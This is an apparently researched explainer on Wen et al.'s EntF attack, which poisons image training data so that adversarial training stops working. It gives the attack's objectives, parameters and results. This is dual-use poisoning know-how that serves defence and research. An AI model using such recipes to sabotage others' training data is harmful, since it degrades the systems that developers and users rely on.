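# Wen et al. (ICLR 2023) on whether adversarial training stops data poisoning

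## Why was adversarial training thought to stop data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. One form slightly changes training images to lower an image classifier's accuracy. By 2022 many researchers regarded adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small distortion of each example, as a dependable defence against that form. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen et al., 2023) challenged this view with an attack called EntF (for "entangled features"), which cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier by 13.31 percentage points under conditions in which researchers expected the defence to work. Rui Wen, Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu, Michael Backes, Tianhao Wang and Yang Zhang presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations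 (ICLR) in 2023, which gave it an oral presentation and listed it among the top 25% of papers.

Wen and colleagues came from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, Radboud University Nijmegen and the University of Virginia. Rui Wen later made the paper a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wen, 2024). In it, Wen credits Zhao with the first idea of poisoning adversarial training; Wen then devised the stronger attack and ran the experiments.

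### Poisoning with correct labels

A classifier's clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, lowers this accuracy overall. A targeted attack aims at particular test images, and a backdoor attack leaves the model working normally until a trigger pattern appears in the input. Older indiscriminate attacks corrupted the labels, for instance by labeling dog pictures "cat", which anyone who checks the data can catch. Clean-label poisoning keeps every label correct and alters only the pixels, too slightly for a viewer to notice.

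The poison budget, written $\epsilon_{poi}$, is the most that any pixel value may change. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most eight steps. The poisoner replaces an image $x$ with $x' = x + \delta_{poi}$, where $\|\delta_{poi}\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{poi}$ and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single value. The poisoner alters the training set once, releases it, and has no further influence. The victim then chooses the network and training method and trains on the altered set.

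*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that large models need so much data that developers scrape it from the web automatically, with less and less human supervision. A poisoner can therefore get altered images into someone's training set by posting them online.

One reason to poison data is sabotage. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues cited a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. They also mentioned an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products, which Kaspersky denied.

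The other reason is self-protection. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post selfies that look normal to friends but are useless to companies that scrape them for face recognition. Fowl and colleagues imagined social media firms altering all their users' pictures this way before publishing them. Papers in this tradition call the person who alters the images the "defender", which can confuse readers from the security side. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so if adversarial training lets a victim of sabotage train safely, it also lets a scraper defeat the protection on people's photographs.

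### Shortcuts

Standard training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Examples with a high loss drive large adjustments, and an example whose loss is already close to zero teaches the model almost nothing. Huang and colleagues exploited this. They trained a model of their own (the reference model) and, alternating with its training steps, adjusted the noise on each image so as to make the loss smaller still:

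$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{poi}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the reference model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the label, $L$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. Both minimisations lower the same loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common network called ResNet-18 reaches 94.77% clean test accuracy after ordinary training on the original images. Huang and colleagues report 19.93% after training on images altered with a budget of 8/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

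Fowl and colleagues instead made the loss larger. They took a model already trained on clean data, froze it, and perturbed every training image until the model tended to misclassify it, but kept the true labels. Such images are called adversarial examples, and researchers had until then studied them mostly as an attack on trained models. They were even more damaging as training data, seemingly because the perturbation carries real features of another class. A picture of a hen acquires faint ostrich features but keeps the label "hen", so the new model learns to associate ostrich features with hens. To check this, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each perturbed image with the class that the frozen model predicted for it. Models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean images.

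The two recipes look like opposites, but they produce noise with a common property. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the perturbations of the leading attacks were linearly separable, meaning that a simple weighted sum of pixel values could sort the noise alone by label. They then synthesised noise with that property directly, without the elaborate optimisation, and it was enough to make an attack succeed. On this account, the noise works as a shortcut, an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in training but is absent at test time. The network learns this pattern and neglects the shapes of the objects in the pictures, such as dogs and ships.

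### Adversarial training and the budget rule

Researchers developed adversarial training for a different problem, that of adversarial examples shown to a finished model. A victim who applies it to a poisoned dataset $D_p$ solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{adv}} L\big(F_\theta(x'+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The pair $(x', y)$ is a poisoned image with its label, and $F_\theta$ is the target model, which the victim is training. The inner maximum selects the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss without changing any pixel value by more than the training budget $\epsilon_{adv}$. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss. With a training budget of zero, no perturbation is allowed and the formula describes standard training.

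Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the victim approximates the solution with projected gradient descent. This method changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the permitted range, and repeats. Wen et al. used ten changes of 2/255 each. The search starts afresh at every training step, unlike in training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. A model can memorise what Fowl and colleagues' fixed poisons have in common, but adversarial training requires it to classify correctly everywhere in a small region around each image.

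Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 94.62% accuracy with standard training and 85.18% with adversarial training at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The defence is worth using only if poisoning would reduce accuracy by more than this 9.44-point gap.

Tao and colleagues gave the strongest argument that it would work. They called the average loss on a distribution of data the natural risk, $R_{nat}$, and the average of the worst loss within $\epsilon$ of each example the adversarial risk, $R_{adv}$. Let $D$ be the clean distribution and $\hat D$ the poisoned one. To measure how far apart they lie, pair off clean and poisoned examples with the same label and note the widest gap in any pair. The smallest widest gap that any pairing can achieve is, in essence, the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A poisoner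 who keeps to a budget of $\epsilon$ keeps $\hat D$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $D$. The theorem states that, for any classifier $f$ whatever,

$$R_{nat}(f, D)\;\le\;\max_{D' \in B(\hat D,\,\epsilon)} R_{nat}(f, D')\;=\;R_{adv}(f, \hat D)$$

where $B(\hat D, \epsilon)$ contains every distribution within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. The inequality follows because distance is symmetric. If the poisoned data lie within $\epsilon$ of the clean data, then the clean data lie within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned data, so $D$ is one of the candidates over which the maximum runs. The equality holds because the worst distribution in that set is the one that moves each poisoned example to the worst point in its own neighbourhood, which is what adversarial risk measures. The error on clean data can therefore be no larger than the adversarial error on the poisoned data, the quantity that adversarial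 training reduces.

The same reasoning works for a single image, which can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate for every pixel value. The poisoner moves the point $x$ to $x'$, changing each coordinate by at most $\epsilon_{poi}$. The victim then searches for the highest loss in a "ball" of radius $\epsilon_{adv}$ around $x'$ (a cube, under this measure of distance). If $\epsilon_{adv} \ge \epsilon_{poi}$, the ball contains the original $x$, so a thorough search finds a loss at least as high as the loss on $x$. This worst loss is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss, and reducing it lowers the bound. The inequality holds however the poisoner chose the perturbation, but the bound is useful only if training can lower it.

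This suggests a rule of thumb that the poison will do little harm if the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes this as the field's traditional consensus, and Wen and colleagues set out to challenge it.

Experiments at the time supported the rule. Tao and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 with both budgets at 8/255. Standard training on the poisoned sets gave accuracies from 9.40% to 61.35%. Adversarial training gave 82.84% to 86.74%, a range that includes the 85.18% it achieves on clean data. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped (10.52% to 63.36%), so the protection came from searching for worst-case perturbations. This is good evidence about those six attacks, but none was designed to counter adversarial training, and an attacker who expects the defence might do better.

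Tao and colleagues also offered a mechanism, using a toy problem with two classes. One feature of the data is strong, with an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Many others are weak, with averages of only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.01. The strong feature is robust, meaning a small perturbation cannot reverse it, and the weak ones are non-robust. A poisoner with a budget of $2\eta$ can make every weak feature point to the wrong class. The best classifier for the poisoned data relies on these features, and if there are enough of them, they outweigh the strong one on clean data. An adversarially trained linear classifier with the same budget gives them no weight, because a feature that the inner search can reverse does not help in the worst case. It relies on the strong feature instead and recovers most of its accuracy.

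To apply the rule, the victim needs a rough idea of the poison budget. The theorem gives no guarantee if the training budget is too small, and its bound becomes loose if the training budget is too large. When Tao and colleagues tested attacks with a budget of 0.5, measured this time as the overall length of the perturbation, the best training budgets were smaller, between about 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the attack.

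### Two attacks with larger budgets

Before EntF, at least two groups had claimed they could poison adversarial training. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) presented the ADVIN attack in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They reasoned that noise made with a standard model contains only non-robust features, which adversarial training discards, so they made theirs with an adversarially trained reference model. They also pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class, the next in a fixed cycle, so that the target model would learn a consistent false association.

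In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) extended Huang and colleagues' method with robust error-minimising noise (REM). REM keeps the loss low even after an adversary has perturbed the poisoned image. It also keeps the loss low when the image is randomly cropped or flipped, and noise without this property lost its effect.

Both attacks did serious damage. Wen objects that they needed a poison budget at least twice the training budget, which the thesis calls impractical. Wen adds that adversarial training's failure in this setting is unsurprising, because the clean image already lies outside the ball that the victim searches. The two papers' own results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 can be used to check this objection.

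| Attack | Poison budget | Training budget | Accuracy after training on clean data | Accuracy after training on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVIN (Wang and colleagues) | 32/255 | 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% |
| REM (Fu and colleagues) | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.51% | 48.16% |
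| REM | 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.79% | 36.37% |

For REM the description is accurate: the strong results come at exactly twice the training budget. For ADVIN it is, if anything, generous. The headline experiment used four times the training budget, and at twice the budget the loss of clean accuracy had shrunk to about half a point. (Wang and colleagues cared more about accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images, which still fell from 52.54% to 44.25% in that setting.)

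REM's larger budget does not fully explain its success. When Fu and colleagues gave Huang and colleagues' original noise the same advantage, with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, adversarial training still reached 88.62% accuracy. REM therefore exploits a real weakness in adversarial training when the poison budget is the larger of the two. Fu and colleagues did not think it could work when the poison budget is no larger than the training budget, because the adversary in the inner search can then always choose the perturbation that cancels the poison and restores the original image. The worst-case loss cannot fall below the loss on the clean image, so the noise does not suppress it. They concluded that the poison budget should be larger than the training budget. This is the same geometric argument that Tao and colleagues made, reached from the attacker's side.

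## How does the attack work, and why does the theorem not prevent it?

Fu and colleagues' argument covers poison that works by keeping the training loss low, but EntF works by keeping it high. It alters images so that a robust classifier extracts similar features from different classes, which leaves the victim's model little to learn from. Wen et al. trace the idea to older attacks that corrupted labels. A clean-label poisoner cannot change labels, so EntF mixes the classes' features inside the network instead.

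### What the poisoner can do

The poisoner has the whole clean training set and can change every image, but cannot change the labels or control the victim's training. The victim has only the altered images. In the main experiments, the poisoner and the victim both use a perturbation budget of 8/255, so by the rule of thumb the defence should work.

Access to the clean data gives the poisoner a large advantage, because the poisoner can train a good robust model and study it, while the victim cannot. Assuming this access is reasonable for an organisation that publishes its own dataset and wants to stop others from training on it. It is less reasonable for a person posting selfies, who holds only a small fraction of the scraper's data. Wen et al. concede that the assumption may fail for private data and leave attacks that don't use a reference model to future work.

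### Three steps

Ideally, a poisoner would choose each perturbation by its effect on the victim's finished model. Fowl and colleagues explain that this is impractical for neural networks because each step of the optimisation would have to trace the effect of the pixels through an entire training run. They used a frozen model instead, and EntF does the same.

The poisoner first trains the reference model $F^*$ on the clean images, using adversarial training with a budget $\epsilon_{ref}$ of 4/255.

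Next, the poisoner computes an average for each class. Just before its last layer, a classifier has turned the image into a list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18). The last layer scores the classes by taking weighted sums of these numbers, so it can separate two classes only if their features differ. If the network has $L$ layers, $F^*_{L-1}(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$. The average over all clean images $X_y$ of class $y$ is the class centroid:

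$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x \in X_y} F^*_{L-1}(x)$$

Finally, the poisoner perturbs every image. EntF-push moves an image's features as far as possible from the centroid of its own class:

$$\max_{\|\delta_{poi}\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{poi}} \big\|F^*_{L-1}(x+\delta_{poi}) - \mu_y\big\|_2$$

EntF-pull moves them as close as possible to the centroid of the nearest other class, $y'$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_{poi}\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{poi}} \big\|F^*_{L-1}(x+\delta_{poi}) - \mu_{y'}\big\|_2$$

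The budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, while $\|\cdot\|_2$ measures straight-line distance between features. Each image has its own nearest class, so EntF-pull may move one dog image towards the cat class and another towards the horse class. EntF-pull is slower than EntF-push because the poisoner must first measure and rank the distances from each image to the centroids. Both variants run 300 steps of projected gradient descent per image, with a step size of 0.4/255.

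### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a reference model describes each image by only two features, and the training set contains two cats and two dogs. The cat centroid is at (2, 0) and the dog centroid is at (6, 0). The poison budget lets the poisoner move an image's features by up to 2.5 units in any direction.

| Image | Features before | Features after EntF-pull |
|---|---|---|
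| First cat | (2, 3) | (4, 1.5) |
| Second cat | (2, −3) | (4, −1.5) |
| First dog | (6, 3) | (4, 1.5) |
| Second dog | (6, −3) | (4, −1.5) |

Every cat starts 5 units from the dog centroid, so EntF-pull moves it halfway there, and every dog moves halfway to the cat centroid. Before the attack, a vertical line through 4 separates the classes. Afterwards, each dog is at the same point as a cat. A classifier that relies on these two features can get at most one image in each pair right, even though all four images still look like the animals they are labeled as.

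Moving the images farther would not help the poisoner here. If each image could move 5 units, both cats would land on the dog centroid and both dogs on the cat centroid. The classes would swap places, and a model could separate them perfectly. It would then misclassify clean images, which is how class-targeted attacks such as ADVIN cause harm.

The EntF-push formula does not direct an image towards another class. The first cat, for example, gets farthest from its own centroid by moving straight up to (2, 5.5), where there are no dogs. In a real network, the image often ends up near another class anyway, probably because a trained classifier's features mostly encode the differences between classes, so moving far from one class brings an image closer to others. Wen's plots of the features show images from several classes overlapping after EntF-push. EntF-push did slightly more damage than EntF-pull.

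### Why the theorem gives little protection

The theorem of Tao and colleagues still holds for EntF, but it guarantees only that the clean error is no higher than the adversarial error on the poisoned data. If that adversarial error is 45%, the clean error could be anything up to 45%. Wen et al. point out that the theorem provides a defence only if adversarial training can make the adversarial error small, which it could for earlier attacks but cannot for EntF.

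The theorem shows that when the budgets are equal, no poison can produce a model that does well on the poisoned distribution under worst-case perturbations but badly on clean data. ADVIN did produce such a model with its larger poison budget. Wang and colleagues report that their victim model reached over 95% accuracy on perturbed training images, compared with about 70% for a model trained on clean data, but did badly on clean test images. An attacker limited to equal budgets therefore has to stop the victim's model from learning the poisoned data well.

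The attack can work with a poison budget of 8/255 because the victim's adversarial training perturbs the poisoned images further. The poisoner moves an image by up to 8/255, and the inner search moves it by up to 8/255 more, possibly in the same direction, so the model must classify images as far as 16/255 from the originals. The search region contains the clean image, as the theorem requires, but it also contains images that are much harder to classify.

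Tao, Feng and colleagues, in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, analyse a toy problem in which this addition is easy to follow. Like their earlier one, it has a single strong feature and many weak ones. A poisoner with budget $\epsilon$ shrinks the strong feature's average from 1 to $1-\epsilon$, and the victim's search, with the same budget, shrinks it further to $1-2\epsilon$. Their proof that adversarial training still finds the right classifier assumes that $\epsilon$ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the poison and the search together cancel the strong feature, leaving nothing to learn from. Although no such budget could erase a dog from a photograph, EntF may well cancel some of the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, which are presumably weaker than those that distinguish a dog from a ship.

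The bound is also loose without any poison. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.14% on clean test images and 51.71% when an attacker perturbed them by up to 8/255. The theorem uses only the second figure, the model's robust accuracy, so it guarantees a clean accuracy of only about 51%. An attack could lower clean accuracy by about 33 points without contradicting the theorem, and EntF-push lowers it less than that, to 71.57%.

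Even 51% is an overestimate, because projected gradient descent can miss the worst perturbation. On a similar model, Tao and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 50.63% with 20 steps of this method and 46.99% with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The theorem also concerns whole distributions of images, while a victim trains on a finite sample that the model can partly memorise. The 70% accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured on perturbed clean training images would therefore have been a poor estimate of robust accuracy on test images.

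### Evidence for entanglement

Wen et al. tracked the adversarial risk over 100 passes through the training data and found that it stayed higher on the poisoned data than on clean data. This is the most direct check of the argument about the theorem, since it measures the quantity in the bound. But it does not show that entanglement is the cause, because anything that made the images hard to learn would also keep the risk high.

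Wen et al.'s feature plots bear more directly on entanglement. They use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that neighbours stay close together. Clean CIFAR-10 images form distinct groups, and EntF makes the groups overlap. However, the plotted features come from a clean reference model trained at 4/255, the same budget the attack uses. The attack optimises distances in that kind of feature space, so some overlap is guaranteed.

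Variants of the attack provide better evidence. When Wen et al. reversed the EntF-push objective, so that each image moved towards its own class centroid, the accuracy of the adversarially trained victim rose from 84.88% to 88.72%. An optimised perturbation of this size therefore does not always spoil the data, and its effect depends on whether it mixes the classes or moves them apart.

The rise does not necessarily mean that the model is better in every respect. Tao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with perturbations that made each image easier to classify correctly. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. They argue that the perturbations strengthened fragile patterns that are useful on clean images but easy for an attacker to reverse. The same effect could explain part of the gain from the reversed EntF.

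Wen et al. also tested a weaker form of EntF-pull that pairs classes whose centroids are close together and moves each image towards the centroid of its partner class. Accuracy fell by 6.67 points to 78.21%, compared with losses of 11.89 points for ordinary EntF-pull and 13.31 for EntF-push. The plots show the same order, with classes overlapping less than in the full attacks. Wen et al. attribute the difference to EntF-pull choosing a direction for each image, which gives more varied overlaps than a fixed pairing of classes.

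Wen et al. plotted the features of six earlier attacks, including ADVIN, REM and the methods of Huang et al. and Fowl et al., and found the classes well separated in every case. None of these attacks does much harm to adversarial training when the budgets are equal. Wen et al. take this as confirmation that entanglement is sufficient to degrade adversarial training, but the failure of attacks that leave the classes separable suggests instead that entanglement may be necessary. The evidence that it is sufficient comes from EntF itself. Entanglement cannot be necessary at every budget, since ADVIN degrades adversarial training at 32/255 with data that the victim's model fits almost perfectly.

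### Why the reference model must be robust

Wen et al. varied the reference model's training budget from zero (standard training) to 8/255 and tested the resulting poisons on two kinds of victim. As the reference model became more robust, the poison became stronger against an adversarially trained victim but weaker against a victim that used standard training. Budgets between 2/255 and 8/255 worked well against the adversarially trained victim. Poison made with a standard reference model reduced the accuracy of a victim that used standard training to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

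The poisoner has to alter the features that the victim's model will use. Non-robust patterns are the easiest to change, so gradient descent on a standard reference model finds them first, and the resulting poison is ineffective against an adversarially trained victim. In a robust reference model, altering these patterns barely changes the features, so the poisoner's search has to alter robust patterns, which the victim's model will also depend on.

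Perturbations made with a standard reference model look like random noise. The more robust the reference model, the more the perturbations follow the content of the picture.

Wang and colleagues built ADVIN on the same reasoning, which they first tested with a simpler attack and a poison budget of 32/255. Poison made with a standard model had almost no effect on adversarial training, but poison made the same way with a robust model lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

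This dependence on the reference model qualifies the claim in Wen and colleagues' abstract that entangled features make data less useful for training whether or not the victim trains adversarially. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared the features of clean and poisoned images using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Attacks that defeated standard training lowered the mutual information, but EntF left it close to its value for clean data, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues classed EntF as ineffective against standard training. The most likely reason is the robust reference model, since Wen's own experiments show that using one weakens the attack against standard victims. Wen and colleagues' hybrid attack uses both robust and standard reference models to try to avoid this trade-off.

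### How much the new loss adds

EntF differs from Fowl and colleagues' attack in using a robust reference model and in measuring success by distances between features. To test how much the second change contributes, Wen et al. kept the robust reference model but went back to cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The untargeted version of the attack raises this loss and can move the image towards any wrong class.

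| Dataset | Accuracy after untargeted cross-entropy attack | Accuracy after EntF-push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 72.86% | 71.57% | 1.29 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50.45% | 47.29% | 3.16 points |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 45.47% | 41.32% | 4.15 points |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary untargeted cross-entropy causes 90% as much damage as EntF-push. The figure falls to 74% on CIFAR-100 and 61% on TinyImageNet. Wen et al. accept that untargeted cross-entropy also entangles features to some extent, and argue that the harder datasets show the value of the new loss. That is fair, but the main CIFAR-10 result is due much more to the robust reference model and the untargeted direction than to feature distances.

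Neither ingredient was new. Fowl and colleagues had used untargeted cross-entropy and, according to Tao and colleagues, had also tried adversarially trained reference models without producing an effective attack. The code that Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) released reuses Fowl and colleagues' software for the gradient steps. Tao and colleagues had combined untargeted cross-entropy with a slightly robust reference model, with both the poison budget and the training budget at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.91 and 6.22 points across five network architectures on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues were studying robust accuracy, for which a different attack worked better, and gave the drop little attention.

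Researchers also had a reason to prefer targeted attacks, which push all images of one class towards the same wrong class. Fowl and colleagues tested both kinds of attack against standard training on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The untargeted attack left 36.63% accuracy and the targeted one only 1.45%. They suspected that untargeted perturbations push images into a few wrong classes, which makes the added patterns less useful for telling labels apart, so the network ignores them. Wang and colleagues reached a similar preference when attacking adversarial training. They tried moving each image towards its most confusing wrong class, which resembles EntF-pull, and rejected the method because it did not lower robust accuracy.

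Wen et al. found that the untargeted attack is instead the stronger one when the budgets are equal and the measure is clean accuracy. The targeted attack then fails completely, while untargeted cross-entropy lowers the victim's clean accuracy by 12.02 points. The targeted attack creates a consistent wrong association that the victim's model can learn, and at equal budgets the theorem limits the harm when a model learns the poisoned data well.

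## How much accuracy does the attack cost?

In Wen et al.'s main experiment, the poisoner alters all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the victim adversarially trains a ResNet-18 on them. The poisoner's perturbations and those used in adversarial training are both limited to 8/255. Wen et al. tested EntF and several earlier attacks under these conditions.

| Poison | Clean test accuracy | Change in points |
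|---|---|---|
| None | 84.88% | |
| Hypocritical (Tao and colleagues) | 84.96% | +0.08 |
| Error-minimising noise (Huang and colleagues) | 84.91% | +0.03 |
| One random pattern per class | 84.06% | −0.82 |
| AdvPoison (Fowl and colleagues) | 83.11% | −1.77 |
| ADVIN (Wang and colleagues) | 86.76% | +1.88 |
| Hypocritical+ (Tao and colleagues) | 86.56% | +1.68 |
| REM (Fu and colleagues) | 84.21% | −0.67 |
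| EntF-pull | 72.99% | −11.89 |
| EntF-push | 71.57% | −13.31 |

No earlier attack in the table lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 1.77 points. REM lowered it slightly less than adding the same random pattern to every image in a class did, and ADVIN and Hypocritical+ raised it a little. EntF-push lowered accuracy by 13.31 points, from 84.88% to 71.57%, which almost doubled the error rate.

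The paper's abstract describes EntF as "7×" better than existing methods. Wen and colleagues get this figure by dividing EntF's accuracy drop of 13.31 points by AdvPoison's 1.77, which gives about 7.5. This comparison uses the targeted version of AdvPoison, whose formula co-author Zhao gives in a talk, *Failures of Computer Vision in Adversarial Scenarios* (2023). Against Wen and colleagues' own untargeted version, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

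Wen's tables give one figure per setting and no spread across runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Different groups' clean baselines for a ResNet-18 at this training budget roughly indicate the normal variation. Most are within half a point of one another, and the lowest is less than three points below Wen's. EntF's effect is much larger than any of these differences. The 1.42-point gap between EntF-push and EntF-pull and the ranking of the earlier attacks are less certain.

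A separate group, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), measured nearly the same effect. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, they report 73.61% accuracy after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 poisoned with EntF, compared with 81.06% to 85.78% for seven other poisons. For at least five of those seven, they reported the best result from five forms of adversarial training. If they did the same for EntF, ordinary adversarial training may have scored below 73.61%.

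Zhu, Yu and Gao also trained a model on the EntF images in the standard way and got 83.10% accuracy. That is about 11 points below the usual result on clean images but almost 10 points above their result with adversarial training, so in their tests the defence made the poisoned model less accurate.

### Other datasets, networks and training methods

Accuracy fell by a similar amount on harder datasets and with other networks. In each row below, both budgets are 8/255, and Wen et al. computed the poison with a ResNet-18 reference model.

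| Dataset | Victim's network | Clean data | Poisoned data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.88% | 71.57% | 13.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 59.50% | 47.29% | 12.21 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 51.95% | 41.32% | 10.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 86.58% | 73.05% | 13.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 75.99% | 64.66% | 11.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 87.22% | 74.35% | 12.87 |
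| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 80.11% | 67.21% | 12.90 |

EntF lowered accuracy by fewer percentage points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the classifiers for those two datasets started with lower accuracy. They lost about 20% of their clean accuracy, compared with 16% on CIFAR-10.

EntF entangles the features of one particular reference model, so a victim could have escaped the attack by training a different network that learned different features. But the attack worked on all four other networks, and ResNet-34 lost slightly more accuracy than ResNet-18. The poisoner therefore does not need to know which of these networks the victim will use.

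However, all five networks are convolutional, which means they scan the image with small filters. Wen et al. did not test transformers, the other main type of image classifier. The images are also small, 32 by 32 pixels in the two CIFAR datasets and 64 by 64 in TinyImageNet, so the results may not hold for photographs of ordinary size.

Wen et al. also tested two popular variants of adversarial training. TRADES rewards the model both for classifying the training images correctly and for giving similar answers when an adversary perturbs them. MART gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong. With both variants, as with the ordinary method, the model trained on poisoned data ended with much lower accuracy than the one trained on clean data. Wen et al. report these results only as curves of accuracy during training.

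In all three cases accuracy rose steadily and levelled off. In standard training on shortcut poisons, accuracy instead rises for a few passes and then collapses. With Huang and colleagues' noise, for example, Zhu, Yu and Gao recorded a final accuracy of 10.09%, but a peak of 40.80% at the best of four learning rates. A victim of such a poison can recover some accuracy by stopping early, but this does not work against EntF because accuracy has no early peak.

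### Changing the budgets

Wen et al. also tested the rule of thumb on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of budgets. The figures in brackets are the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on clean data at the same training budget.

| Poison budget | Training budget 4/255 | Training budget 8/255 | Training budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% |
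| 4/255 | 84.37% (−5.94) | 79.25% (−5.63) | 69.35% (−4.43) |
| 8/255 | 75.39% (−14.92) | 71.57% (−13.31) | 63.73% (−10.05) |
| 16/255 | 50.27% (−40.04) | 60.29% (−24.59) | 53.03% (−20.75) |

In six of the nine combinations, the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget, which satisfies the rule. In these, the victim's accuracy fell by between 4.43 and 20.75 points. When the two budgets were equal, the drop grew with their size, from 5.94 points at 4/255 to 13.31 at 8/255 and 20.75 at 16/255.

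Raising the training budget does not solve the victim's problem. Against a poison budget of 8/255, doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts the accuracy lost to the poison by about a quarter, from 13.31 to 10.05 points. But the stronger training also lowers accuracy on clean data by 11.10 points, so the victim ends up with 63.73% accuracy instead of 71.57%. The best result against this poison, 75.39%, came from the smallest training budget, which is half the poison budget and breaks the rule.

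With a poison budget of 8/255, Wen et al. measured 46.57% accuracy after REM when the training budget was 4/255, and 84.21% when it was 8/255. Doubling the training budget therefore defeats REM almost completely, but makes little difference to EntF. REM is a much stronger attack than EntF when the poison budget is twice the training budget.

A proof by Zhu, Yu and Gao helps explain why shortcuts stop working so abruptly. They consider a shortcut that a linear classifier can recognise, made from a fixed pattern for each class that raises or lowers every pixel value by $\epsilon$. If the victim uses a training budget of $\eta$, the poisoner can keep the shortcut intact by strengthening the pattern to $\epsilon + \eta$. The extra $\eta$ offsets anything the victim's search can do, leaving a shortcut of strength $\epsilon$. In this construction, the strength of the surviving shortcut is the poisoner's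 budget minus the victim's, so no shortcut survives when the budgets are equal, but EntF does not need one.

In their experiments, a small increase in the training budget sharply raised accuracy. They trained on Huang and colleagues' noise with a poison budget of 8/255 and without the usual random cropping and flipping. Accuracy was 10.13% at a training budget of 2/255, 18.64% at 3/255 and 69.92% at 4/255. It peaked at 76.53% at 6/255 and then declined, as the stronger training did more harm than good. The rule is therefore too cautious for this shortcut, because a training budget of half the poison budget already weakened the shortcut greatly.

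### How useless is the poisoned data?

Wen and colleagues equate the 13.31-point drop with discarding 83% of the training data. Their experiments on a partly poisoned CIFAR-10 help check what this means. They compare a victim who trains on all the images with one who discards the poisoned images and trains on the rest. If the poisoned images were merely useless, both victims should do equally well.

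| Share poisoned | Poisoned images kept | Poisoned images discarded | Extra harm from keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.41% | 83.66% | 2.25 points |
| 40% | 78.67% | 81.82% | 3.15 points |
| 60% | 75.84% | 79.16% | 3.32 points |
| 80% | 73.56% | 73.23% | −0.33 points |

With 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy is 3.47 points lower than with a fully clean dataset. Losing 10,000 good images accounts for 1.22 points of this drop, and the poisoned images themselves cause the other 2.25 points. The model would therefore be more accurate if it were trained without the poisoned images, and the same is true at 40% and 60% poisoning.

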